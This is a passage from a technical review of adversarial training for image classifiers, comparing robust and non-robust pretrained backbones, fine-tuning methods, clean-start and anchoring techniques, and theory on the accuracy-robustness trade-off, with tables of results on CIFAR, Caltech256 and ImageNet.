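*Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2023) found much larger differences when only a small part of the network was trained. People often fine-tune large models this way to save storage. Adapters are small trainable modules placed inside a frozen network. LoRA adds a trainable correction, with few free parameters, to some of the attention weights. Other methods train only the biases (the constants that each layer adds) or a few extra inputs called prompts. The simplest method, linear probing, trains only the output layer.

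The table shows their results for Swin-B, trained and tested at 8/255. Both backbones were pretrained on ImageNet, the robust one against a three-step attack at 4/255.

| Trained part | CIFAR-10, non-robust backbone: clean / robust (%) | CIFAR-10, robust backbone: clean / robust (%) | Caltech256, non-robust backbone: clean / robust (%) | Caltech256, robust backbone: clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
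| All weights | 87.5 / 51.8 | 93.0 / 59.1 | 62.7 / 34.8 | 77.4 / 49.1 |
| Adapters | 70.3 / 32.8 | 90.2 / 55.7 | 41.5 / 10.3 | 80.2 / 52.7 |
| LoRA | 80.6 / 47.7 | 90.0 / 56.9 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 77.0 / 50.3 |
| Biases | 62.3 / 35.0 | 90.3 / 56.9 | 1.4 / 1.4 | 79.5 / 52.4 |
| Prompts | 66.9 / 35.1 | 90.2 / 57.4 | 45.2 / 18.4 | 79.7 / 53.1 |
| Output layer only | 42.1 / 1.6 | 84.2 / 37.3 | 25.9 / 0.6 | 81.8 / 54.5 |

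The bottom row has a simple explanation. Suppose there are two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. The frozen backbone turns an image *x* into a list of features *g*(*x*), and the output layer computes the weighted sum *w*ᵀ*g*(*x*), whose sign gives the class. The network withstands every permitted change to the image only if

$$y\,w^{\top}g(x)\;>\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\,y\,w^{\top}\big(g(x)-g(x+\delta)\big).$$

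The left side is the network's margin on the unaltered image, and the right side is the most that an attack can take away from it. Training the output layer changes only *w*, and making *w* larger doesn't help because it scales both sides equally. If one feature is +1 for the first class and −1 for the second, but an attacker can shift it by 3, no weight on this feature alone can make the network robust. If a second feature is +0.5 or −0.5 and an attacker can shift it by only 0.2, training can put all the weight on that feature and none on the first. Training the output layer can therefore make use of robust features the pretrained model already has, but can't create new ones.

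The ordinary Swin seems to have had almost no robust features to select, since its robust accuracy stayed below 2%. This is expected under the purification account, in which every unit contains the fragile mixture and only changing the backbone's weights can remove it.

Most of the robust Swin's robustness on Caltech256 came from its pretrained features. When Hua and colleagues trained only a new output layer on unaltered images, the model reached 47.1% robust accuracy. Training that layer on attacked images raised this to 54.5%. When they instead trained all the weights on unaltered images, robust accuracy was only 0.2%.

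Fragile features don't fully explain why the other methods failed, because methods such as LoRA and adapters can change what the backbone computes. LoRA reached 47.7% robust accuracy from the ordinary Swin on CIFAR-10, only about four points less than training all the weights. On Caltech256, its accuracy was 0.3% with and without an attack, no better than guessing among 257 classes. Training the biases gave 1.4% in both cases. These networks had almost certainly become constant classifiers, like the backbones that Ngnawé and colleagues trained at a fixed budget. The fixed 8/255 attack may therefore have stopped them from learning the task at all, so their results don't show how well these methods could do if the attack started weaker.

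Wang, Ding and Wang's sparse fine-tuning supports this doubt, since it made a non-robust ViT-B as robust on CIFAR-10 as training all the weights did. Updating few of the weights can evidently be enough, at least when there are plenty of images, the right weights are chosen and the network can apparently already do the task.

### Training the output layer first

A robust backbone still starts a new task with a random output layer. Hua and colleagues proposed robust linear initialisation, which first freezes the backbone and trains the output layer on attacked images. It then continues adversarial training with all the weights or with one of the parameter-efficient methods.

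This raised clean accuracy by 3.88 points and robust accuracy by 2.44 points compared with a random output layer, averaged over five tasks and four ways of fine-tuning. The table shows the results for training all the weights of the robust Swin.

| Task | Random output layer: clean / robust (%) | Output layer trained first: clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.0 / 59.1 | 94.2 / 60.9 |
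| CIFAR-100 | 74.4 / 35.6 | 76.3 / 37.4 |
| Caltech256 | 77.4 / 49.1 | 83.8 / 55.4 |
| Birds | 70.8 / 31.6 | 74.3 / 32.0 |
| Dogs | 65.9 / 24.8 | 91.6 / 45.6 |

The average gains depend heavily on the dog task. Without it, the gains averaged across the four ways of fine-tuning shrink to 2.3 points of clean accuracy and 0.7 points of robust accuracy. On the bird task, robust accuracy fell by 2.0 points on average, although it rose slightly when all the weights could change.

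Dogs is also an unusual test because the backbone's ImageNet pretraining data may have included some of the test images. Linear probing alone, which leaves the backbone unchanged, reached 91.55% clean and 45.45% robust accuracy. Training all the weights afterwards left clean accuracy the same and raised robust accuracy only to 45.57%, so the method's success on Dogs came mainly from the linear probing.

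Hua and colleagues found more generally that linear probing does well when the backbone's features already suit the task. They compared linear probing with full fine-tuning in many runs, under both ordinary and adversarial training. The better linear probing did in clean accuracy, the better it did in robustness, with a correlation of 0.896. They paired every full fine-tuning run with every linear probing run on the same task, so the points are not independent and the relationship is less certain than this correlation suggests.

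A further comparison on Caltech256 separates the effect of learning the task from the effect of robustness. When the output layer was first trained on unaltered images, the network finished adversarial training with 83.2% clean and 52.9% robust accuracy, which was 5.9 and 3.7 points higher than with a random output layer. First training the layer on attacked images raised clean accuracy by only 0.6 points more and robust accuracy by 2.6 points more. So even with a backbone that was already robust, most of the gain came from training the output layer for the task. On CIFAR-10, where a random output layer already did well, first training the layer on unaltered images added only 0.2 points of robust accuracy.

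The likely reason is that, as with non-robust backbones, a trained output layer keeps the first updates from distorting the backbone's features. But the extra stage also means more training, and Hua and colleagues tried lower learning rates for the two-stage method than for the random output layer. Six of the two-stage method's 20 final runs used one of these lower rates, and all six were on Caltech256 or dogs.

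### What the schedule closes and what it leaves

The early comparisons all used a fixed budget for both kinds of backbone, which puts the non-robust one at a disadvantage. Ngnawé and colleagues also fine-tuned robust versions of four of their backbones, which allows a fairer comparison. The table compares each non-robust backbone, trained with a gradually rising budget, with its robust counterpart, trained at a fixed 4/255.

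| Backbone and task | Non-robust, scheduled: clean / robust (%) | Robust, fixed: clean / robust (%) | Robust backbone's lead in robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, aircraft | 58.6 / 13.2 | 63.0 / 43.3 | 30.1 |
| Swin-B, aircraft | 73.8 / 32.0 | 74.0 / 56.5 | 24.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B, aircraft | 78.4 / 38.0 | 78.3 / 62.0 | 24.0 |
| ResNet-50, aircraft | 53.1 / 11.1 | 63.1 / 41.8 | 30.7 |
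| ViT-B, Caltech256 | 78.7 / 41.7 | 78.7 / 57.7 | 16.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B, Caltech256 | 89.4 / 61.5 | 85.2 / 67.1 | 5.7 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech256 | 76.6 / 34.7 | 71.3 / 48.8 | 14.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B, cars | 88.9 / 57.7 | 86.1 / 68.4 | 10.7 |

In six of the eight pairs, the non-robust backbone's clean accuracy was higher than the robust one's or within 0.2 points of it. At a fixed budget, the non-robust Swin had finished at 7.7% on aircraft, so the schedule nearly closed a 66-point gap. But the robust backbone still had higher robust accuracy in every pair, by at least 24 points on aircraft.

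In the ViT, Swin and ResNet-50 pairs, both models had the same pretraining data. The ordinary ConvNeXt was pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a larger collection of 14 million images, and then on ordinary ImageNet, while the robust one was pretrained only on ordinary ImageNet. The extra data may explain the ordinary ConvNeXt's clean accuracy, but it makes the robust ConvNeXt's lead under attack more impressive.

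Giving both backbones the same schedule doesn't close the gap either. On aircraft, the robust Swin reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 49.9% robust accuracy, with the latter still 17.9 points above the ordinary Swin's. The schedule also made the robust Swin less robust than a fixed budget did, and it made the robust ConvNeXt 12.3 points less robust on aircraft. This makes sense because a robust backbone needs little protection from the attack, and the schedule's first 12 epochs use unaltered images, which wears away the backbone's robustness.

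A robust backbone is evidently not always necessary for the best result. CLIP's ConvNeXt, which had no adversarial pretraining, reached 90.9% clean and 74.1% robust accuracy on cars with the schedule, beating the robust ConvNeXt on both measures. The comparison is uneven, because CLIP had learned from about two billion captioned images, probably including many cars. On aircraft, the robust ConvNeXt's robust accuracy was still 11.3 points higher.

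Hua and colleagues concluded that CLIP's larger dataset can't replace robust pretraining. When they trained all the weights on Caltech256 with a fixed budget of 8/255, their CLIP ViT reached 37.2% clean and 5.3% robust accuracy, compared with 71.0% and 36.7% for a robust ViT. Most of that difference came from the fixed budget. With the schedule, Ngnawé and colleagues got 70.7% and 33.7% from a CLIP ViT trained on the same collection of images, using the same Caltech256 split and a similar test. Training only the robust ViT's output layer still gave better results, at 79.4% and 48.2%.

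The amount of adversarial training could explain much of this pattern. A robust ImageNet backbone has already trained against attacks on over a million images. A scheduled run on cars uses about 8,000, and the attack reaches full strength only in the last 13 epochs. Chen and colleagues cite earlier theory that learning a robust classifier takes many more examples than learning an ordinary one. This would explain why robust pretraining added nothing when it reused the CIFAR-10 images, and why it helps so much on small, difficult tasks. One could test this by pretraining backbones adversarially on different amounts of ImageNet data and checking whether their lead grows with the amount.

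### Limited compute and the cost of robust pretraining

*A Guide to Robust Generalization*, the largest comparison of backbones, covers 1,440 settings, combining 40 backbones with six datasets, two training losses and three ways of fine-tuning. Robust backbones clearly performed best when fine-tuning lasted only five epochs or trained only the output layer. When fine-tuning updated all the weights for 50 epochs, backbones with ordinary supervised pretraining performed best.

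The two studies measure different things, so the second finding does not necessarily contradict the matched pairs. The guide tests networks on five kinds of image: unaltered ones, three kinds of attacked ones, and ones with common damage such as blur or snow. A network with high clean accuracy can therefore do well overall even if it is weaker against the attack it trained on. The choice of backbones was also uneven. Only five were robust, all trained on ordinary ImageNet, while many of the 26 with ordinary supervised pretraining had learned from larger collections. Robust pretraining also brought limited returns for larger networks, perhaps partly because it used little data.

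Robust pretraining takes a lot of compute for whoever does it first. Even the short ImageNet runs of Singh and colleagues, with 50 epochs against a two-step attack, take about 190 million image passes. Robust fine-tuning on cars takes about 3 million, with 50 epochs, a seven-step attack and 8,000 images. One robust ImageNet backbone takes about as much compute as 60 of these fine-tuning runs, but it can serve any number of tasks, and anyone can download the robust versions of Swin, ViT, ConvNeXt and ResNet-50. For a model like CLIP, repeating all of the pretraining with attacks would multiply an already enormous amount of compute.

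Robust pretraining doesn't have to start from random weights, however. Singh and colleagues started it from models already trained on clean images. The robust Swin that Ngnawé and colleagues used probably has a similar history, since its label lists pretraining on ImageNet-22k followed by ordinary ImageNet, and adversarial training on all 14 million images would have taken a huge amount of compute. If so, the robust Swin also began as an accurate non-robust model, but its adversarial training took place once, on ImageNet, before the aircraft task began.

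## What an accurate start does to the accuracy-robustness trade-off

The clean start raised both clean and robust accuracy in Singh and colleagues' 50-epoch ImageNet runs. Changing the length of the ramp in Epsilon-Scheduling, however, raises one at the expense of the other. On cars, a longer ramp raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy, a trade-off that may not show up in expected robustness.

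Training can raise a network's clean and robust accuracy together only up to a limit, after which raising one lowers the other. How much an accurate start can help therefore depends on how high that limit is, and researchers disagree about whether any network could be robust and still match the clean accuracy of ordinary training.

### When accuracy depends on fragile features

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task where no classifier can do both. Each input has a label *y* of +1 or −1, one strong feature and *d* weak ones:

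$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1).$$

Suppose *p* = 0.95, so the strong feature gives the right class 95% of the time, and there are 10,000 weak features with η = 0.03. Each weak feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time, but their average has a mean of 0.03*y* and a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that ignores the strong feature and uses the sign of this average is therefore right 99.9% of the time on unaltered inputs.

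An attacker with a budget of 2η, or 0.06 here, can shift every weak feature towards the wrong class. The average of the weak features then centres on −0.03*y*, and the classifier is wrong 99.9% of the time. The same budget barely changes the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1 before the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no cleverer classifier escapes this problem. If a classifier's clean error is *e*, then against this attacker

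$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,e.$$

With *p* = 0.95, robust accuracy can be at most 19 times the clean error rate. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

The bound follows from counting the inputs on which the two kinds of feature disagree. In 5% of unaltered inputs, the strong feature is wrong and the weak ones are right. A classifier that makes only 1% errors overall can be wrong on at most a fifth of these, so on the rest it has to follow the weak features. The attack makes the features disagree on the 95% of inputs whose strong feature is right, and now the weak features are wrong. The attacked inputs look just like the unaltered ones on which the features disagree, but with the classes swapped. The classifier therefore gets at most a fifth of them right, and a fifth of 95% is 19%. (It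 could also make some of its permitted errors on inputs where the features agree, but that would gain it less robust accuracy.)

A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with and without the attack. Between 95% and 100% clean accuracy, each extra point lowers robust accuracy by 19 points. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that for a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier, ordinary training ends with clean accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1%, while minimising the adversarial loss gives 95% for both.

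On this task, a model first trained on clean data must lose accuracy during adversarial training, no matter how long it trains or how much data it uses. Starting from that model might still lead to the robust classifier, but it isn't very promising, because a model that averages the weak features has learned nothing about the strong one.

### How far apart image classes are

Real images may not resemble this task. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from each image to the nearest image of another class, defined as the largest difference in any single pixel value. The table gives the smallest of these distances, with pixel values from 0 to 1. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet's classes.

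| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Smallest distance between training images | Usual budget in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

(The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images.)

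If two classes are at least 2*r* apart, a classifier that chooses the class with the nearest possible image is perfectly accurate and withstands every change smaller than *r*. Such a change leaves an image less than *r* from its own class and more than *r* from the other, so the answer stays the same. On CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance between training images is about 27/255. The guarantee therefore covers the usual budget of 8/255 and also 16/255, but not the 32/255 that Shaeiri and colleagues tried.

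Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not inherent in the images. Their condition is that the classes don't overlap. The two classes do overlap in the task Tsipras and colleagues use, because its strong feature is sometimes wrong and its weak features can take any value.

If Yang and colleagues are right, adversarial training that starts from an accurate model doesn't have to lose any accuracy. But building their classifier requires every possible image of each class, and a training set contains only a sample. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that a sample can be enough for clean accuracy but not for robustness. It describes a family of two-class tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists, and a simple learning algorithm always finds a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy. Yet every learning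 algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy over the family, barely better than guessing. Starting from an accurate model would therefore be of almost no use on these tasks.

Yang and colleagues' own experiments also suggest that the difficulty lies in learning from a sample. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of unaltered training images and about 93% of attacked ones, but only 83.5% and 43.5% of the corresponding test images. Training already succeeds from random weights, so a clean start could help such a network only by leading to a solution that works better on new images. In other cases, such as Mo and colleagues' vision transformer, a randomly initialised network can't even fit the attacked training images.

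Dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed these gaps. With TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises any change the attack makes to the network's output, dropout raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.6% to 52.3% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. With ordinary adversarial training, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and lowered robust accuracy by only 0.4 points. Dropout can evidently prevent some of the accuracy loss without a change in the starting point.

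### How limited data creates a trade-off

A trade-off can appear even when the correct model is perfectly accurate and robust. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows this with linear regression on three inputs. Suppose the true weights are 1, 0 and 1, and the only training example is (0, 0, 1). Many sets of weights fit this example, and the learner chooses the one with the smallest sum of squares. It gets the third weight right and leaves the first two at zero, so only the first weight is wrong.

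Adding a second, correctly labelled example, (1, 1, 0) with target 1, changes the smallest weights that fit both examples to 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The first weight has improved, but the second is now wrong by 0.5. This new error matters more if the second input is typically three times as large as the first, with mean squares of 9 and 1. The average squared error then rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 9, or 2.5, so the extra example has made the model worse on ordinary inputs even though its label is correct.

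Starting from the ordinary model doesn't help here. Gradient descent on the new example changes the first two weights equally, so they again go from 0 and 0 to 0.5 and 0.5. Keeping the model's *predictions* close to those of the ordinary model does help. Among all weights that fit both examples, the ones whose predictions differ least from the ordinary model's are 0.9, 0.1 and 1, and their average squared error is only 0.1.

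Raghunathan and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem about robust self-training, a method from earlier work. An ordinarily trained model first labels a large collection of unlabelled images, and a second model then trains adversarially on both the original and the newly labelled images. In linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, the second model solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ (\theta-\theta_{\text{std}})^{\top}\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{std}})$$

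among all weights that fit the training data and give the same prediction under every permitted change. Here θ_std holds the ordinary model's weights, and Σ measures how strongly the inputs vary, so the expression is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. The true weights also meet the constraints. Moving from the ordinary model to the nearest weights that meet them therefore can't increase the distance from the truth. The second model's clean error is no higher than the ordinary model's, and its robust error equals its clean error.

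Real networks don't meet these assumptions, but on CIFAR-10 the method improved both standard and robust accuracy. The table shows results for a WideResNet-28-10 against 20-step PGD with perturbations of up to 8/255. The last three rows use the same 500,000 unlabelled images.

| Training method | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| TRADES | 84.0 | 55.4 |
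| Robust consistency, no labels for the extra images | 83.2 | 56.5 |
| Robust self-training, adversarial | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | 89.7 | 63.1 |

The gains depend on the accurate model's labels as well as the extra images. With both, TRADES gained 5.7 points of clean accuracy and 7.7 points of robust accuracy. Robust consistency training uses the unlabelled images but only requires the network to give the same answer before and after an attack, and it did about as well as TRADES trained without those images. The accurate model supplies labels here, and the second network doesn't need to start from its weights.

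Raghunathan and colleagues also found that the clean-accuracy gap between ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shrinks as the training set grows, and they suggest that it would vanish with unlimited data. In earlier experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, however, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, mainly on MNIST, and reduced it when there were many. The two patterns could be parts of one curve, since theory by Min and colleagues, which Raghunathan and colleagues cite, predicts that for weak attacks the gap first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks. If the gap eventually vanishes, an accurate model would be most useful on small datasets, where adversarial training reduces accuracy the most.

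### Using the accurate model as an anchor

A clean start uses the accurate model only once, at the beginning, and adversarial training can then move the weights anywhere. Anchoring keeps using the accurate model during training. Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff*, combine the two in a method called ARREST. They train a network on unaltered CIFAR-10 images for 100 epochs and save a frozen copy. They then train it adversarially for 20 epochs at 8/255 with the loss

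$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)+\lambda\, D\big(h_{\theta}(x+\delta),\,h_{\theta_0}(x)\big).$$

The first term is the usual adversarial loss. In the second, *h* is the list of features just before the output layer, and θ₀ is the accurate model's frozen weights. The distance *D* is one minus the absolute value of the cosine similarity between the two lists, and λ is 50. The penalty pulls the features of an attacked image towards those the accurate model computes for the original image.

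A second component, noisy replay, applies during the first ten epochs of adversarial training. If the features of an unaltered image have turned more than a set angle from their original direction, the network trains on that image with random noise instead of the attack. Suzuki and colleagues also tried replaying the image without noise, but then training didn't improve robustness at all.

Their experiments let us separate the effect of the start from that of the anchor. Robust accuracy in this table is accuracy under AutoAttack.

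| Training | ResNet-18: clean / robust (%) | WideResNet-34-10: clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.53 / 0 | 95.37 / 0 |
| Adversarial, random start | 84.71 / 44.19 | 87.14 / 44.04 |
| Adversarial, clean start | 84.08 / 45.36 | 87.54 / 48.74 |
| Clean start and feature penalty | 85.11 / 46.01 | 88.52 / 50.20 |
| Clean start and noisy replay | 85.52 / 45.29 | 88.94 / 48.63 |
| Clean start with both (ARREST) | 86.63 / 46.14 | 90.24 / 50.20 |

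On ResNet-18, the clean start alone raised robust accuracy by 1.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points. The penalty and noisy replay together then raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points and robust accuracy by 0.8. On the WideResNet, they raised clean accuracy by 2.7 points and robust accuracy by 1.5. The clean start seems to have helped the WideResNet much more, adding 4.7 points of robust accuracy. But the random-start figures for the WideResNet come from RobustBench, for a network that another group trained with different settings, so the ResNet-18 result is probably the better guide to the clean start's effect.

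Suzuki and colleagues attribute the gains to how well the robust network preserves the ordinary network's features. On unaltered test images, the cosine similarity between the two networks' features was 0.255 with a random start, 0.753 with a clean start and 0.901 with ARREST. The low value for the random start is weak evidence, because two networks with different random weights can learn equally good features in a different order. Suzuki and colleagues attribute that value to a mismatch between clean and attacked images, but showing this would require comparing two independently trained ordinary networks. Similar features also don't guarantee an accurate classifier, since the clean start greatly raised the similarity without raising ResNet-18's clean accuracy.

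ARREST partly trades robust accuracy for clean accuracy. A stricter angle for noisy replay raises clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy, and a looser one does the reverse. LBGAT, an earlier method that pulls the network towards an ordinary model's outputs instead of its features, reached 88.22% clean and 52.18% robust accuracy on the WideResNet. ARREST's clean accuracy is about two points higher and its robust accuracy about two points lower, so the sums differ by only 0.04 points. On CIFAR-100, ARREST reached 73.05% clean and 24.32% robust accuracy, compared with 70.25% and 26.73% for LBGAT. Both methods have much higher clean accuracy than ordinary adversarial training, but neither is better than the other on both measures.

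Anchoring also works with extra data. When Suzuki and colleagues added the unlabelled images used for robust self-training, ARREST reached 93.17% clean and 55.73% robust accuracy, compared with 91.62% and 54.81% for robust self-training in their setup. ARREST's clean accuracy was only 2.2 points below that of the ordinary WideResNet, though the latter had not trained on the extra images.

An accurate model can also limit how far adversarial training moves the decision boundary. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training pushes the boundary unnecessarily far from the training images in some directions. Unaltered images of other classes can then end up on the wrong side. Their method, helper-based adversarial training, adds altered images with deliberately wrong labels taken from an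 ordinarily trained network. Labeling an image as another class once it has changed enough stops the original class from extending indefinitely in that direction. They report a notable gain in clean accuracy with no loss of robustness.

*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022), which builds partly on their work, also reports excessive margins and uses a teacher model to reduce them. These methods don't require the robust network to start from the accurate model's weights, so they could also help a network that starts from random weights.

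### Weaker attacks near the decision boundary

Some of the lost accuracy may come from attacks that contribute little to robustness. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with attacks of up to 8/255. They called a correctly classified image a boundary sample if an attack of less than 0.8/255 could change its predicted class. When they cut the training attack on these samples to 0.8/255, or left it out, robust accuracy hardly changed, and a suitably weak attack raised clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other correctly classified images sharply reduced robust accuracy.

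Wang and colleagues therefore give boundary samples a smaller, fixed perturbation. They also add a penalty based on two randomly altered versions of the same image, *x*₁ and *x*₂. After attacking both versions, they blend the results, and the network's output for the blend should match the same blend of its outputs for the unattacked versions:

$$f\big(\lambda x_1'+(1-\lambda)x_2'\big)\ \approx\ \lambda f(x_1)+(1-\lambda)f(x_2).$$

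The aim is for the network's output to change gradually as the image changes, instead of staying fixed throughout the perturbation budget and then flipping. The reported trade-off between accuracy and robustness is better than that of 14 recent methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

Neither idea uses an accurate model as an anchor, but the first could matter for a clean start. Ordinary training leaves many images very close to the decision boundary, so a clean-start network should have far more boundary samples than a robust one. The rule would then weaken the attack on many images at first and strengthen it as adversarial training moved them away from the boundary, much like a perturbation schedule. Testing the rule on the car task, where switching abruptly to the full attack ruined an accurate network, would show whether it protects the network as a schedule does.

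### Robust training first, clean training second

The order can also be reversed. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights destroys a network's robustness, as Chen and colleagues and Hua and colleagues both found, but fine-tuning one well-chosen layer need not. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, call their method RiFT. They start from an adversarially trained network and measure how much each layer matters for its robustness:

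$$\mathrm{MRC}_i=\max_{\|\Delta\theta_i\|\le 0.1\,\|\theta_i\|}\ \mathcal L_\varepsilon(\theta+\Delta\theta_i)-\mathcal L_\varepsilon(\theta).$$

One method scores each layer by the largest rise in adversarial loss that changing its weights by up to 10% can cause. To save time, it creates the attacked images once and then searches only for the worst change in the weights. It then freezes every layer except the one with the lowest score and trains that layer on unaltered images.

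Finally, they move in a straight line from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones and choose the point with the highest clean accuracy among those where robust accuracy has fallen by no more than 0.1 points. Across three networks and three datasets, clean accuracy rose by around 1.5 points. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy also rose by about 0.3 points on the first part of the line, while fine-tuning a layer that mattered more for robustness gave the worst trade-off.

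Zhu and colleagues argue that this contradicts Tsipras and colleagues' claim that accurate and robust classifiers need fundamentally different features, but the result does not establish this. Even on Tsipras and colleagues' task, a classifier that has not yet reached the limit of the trade-off can improve in both accuracy and robustness, so a gain of 1.5 points shows only that adversarial training had stopped short of that limit. The result does suggest that at least one layer of a robust network can move towards what ordinary training would produce without losing accuracy or robustness. If adversarial training starts from an ordinarily trained network, it might never have to move that layer far.

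Ordinary training also changes robustness as it proceeds. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a non-robust ViT-B on unaltered images and attacked it repeatedly during training, with a budget of only 1/255. On Caltech256, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 updates. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% at around update 400, then fell to about 10% by the end. The same rise and fall occurred within the first three epochs with seven fine-tuning methods.

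Li and colleagues explain this with a version of Tsipras and colleagues' model. They calculate that fine-tuning more weights lets a classifier reach 99% accuracy with even weaker features, which makes it more fragile. But they mistakenly count each feature's second contribution as independent of the first. In their model, full fine-tuning doubles every weight, which doesn't change the sign of the weighted sum for any input, so reaching 99% accuracy still takes features just as strong as before. The measurements don't depend on this calculation, and it remains plausible that the network first learns more robust features and then adds fragile ones to gain the last few points of accuracy.

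A clean phase before adversarial training may therefore have a best length, long enough for the network to learn the task but short enough to stop before further training makes it easier to attack for little gain in accuracy. This fits Ngnawé and colleagues' runs on cars, where a jump to a budget of 4/255 after five clean epochs did much less harm than the same jump after 12. But Li and colleagues measured robustness at 1/255, and a network with 25% robust accuracy at that budget may have almost none at 4/255. Measuring the robustness of the five-epoch and 12-epoch networks at several budgets just before the jump would show whether the loss of robustness explains the difference.

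### The accuracy cost of published robust models

How much clean accuracy robust models lose depends on which ordinary model they are compared with. Bunzel compared all 186 robust models on RobustBench with several references. The table shows how many points lower the robust models' clean accuracy is on average. The median and best models come from public leaderboards of ordinary classifiers. For many architectures, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary model and used a related architecture instead, so the last column includes only exact matches.

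| Dataset and budget | Below the best ordinary model | Below the median ordinary model | Below the same or a related architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget of 0.5 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The comparison with the best ordinary model shows how much accuracy someone gives up by choosing a robust model, but it also includes the effects of differences in architecture and training data. The last column comes closest to measuring the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself, although it is based on only ten models for CIFAR-100.

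Even the exact matches are imperfect comparisons. For ImageNet, Bunzel used each architecture's original published weights even where newer training recipes give higher accuracy, which probably makes the loss of accuracy look smaller. The averages also include old and weak robust models, which makes the loss look larger. The ten most robust ImageNet models averaged 77.9% clean accuracy, compared with 73.1% for all 30, and the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 averaged 93.7%, compared with 87.5% for all 98. All the robust models date from 2018 to 2024, so newer methods such as *Robust Alignment* are missing.

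RobustBench's labels don't include the starting point, so we can't tell from these averages whether a clean start reduces the loss of clean accuracy. Singh and colleagues provide the nearest comparison. Their clean-start networks with convolutional stems lost roughly 8 to 12 points of clean accuracy in 50 epochs with light augmentation. That is about the average loss on ImageNet, or slightly more, so an accurate start doesn't eliminate the loss. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the model that comes closest to the best ordinary model's clean accuracy is 4.3 points below it. This model combines a robust classifier with a non-robust one, so it still uses an accurate network after training.
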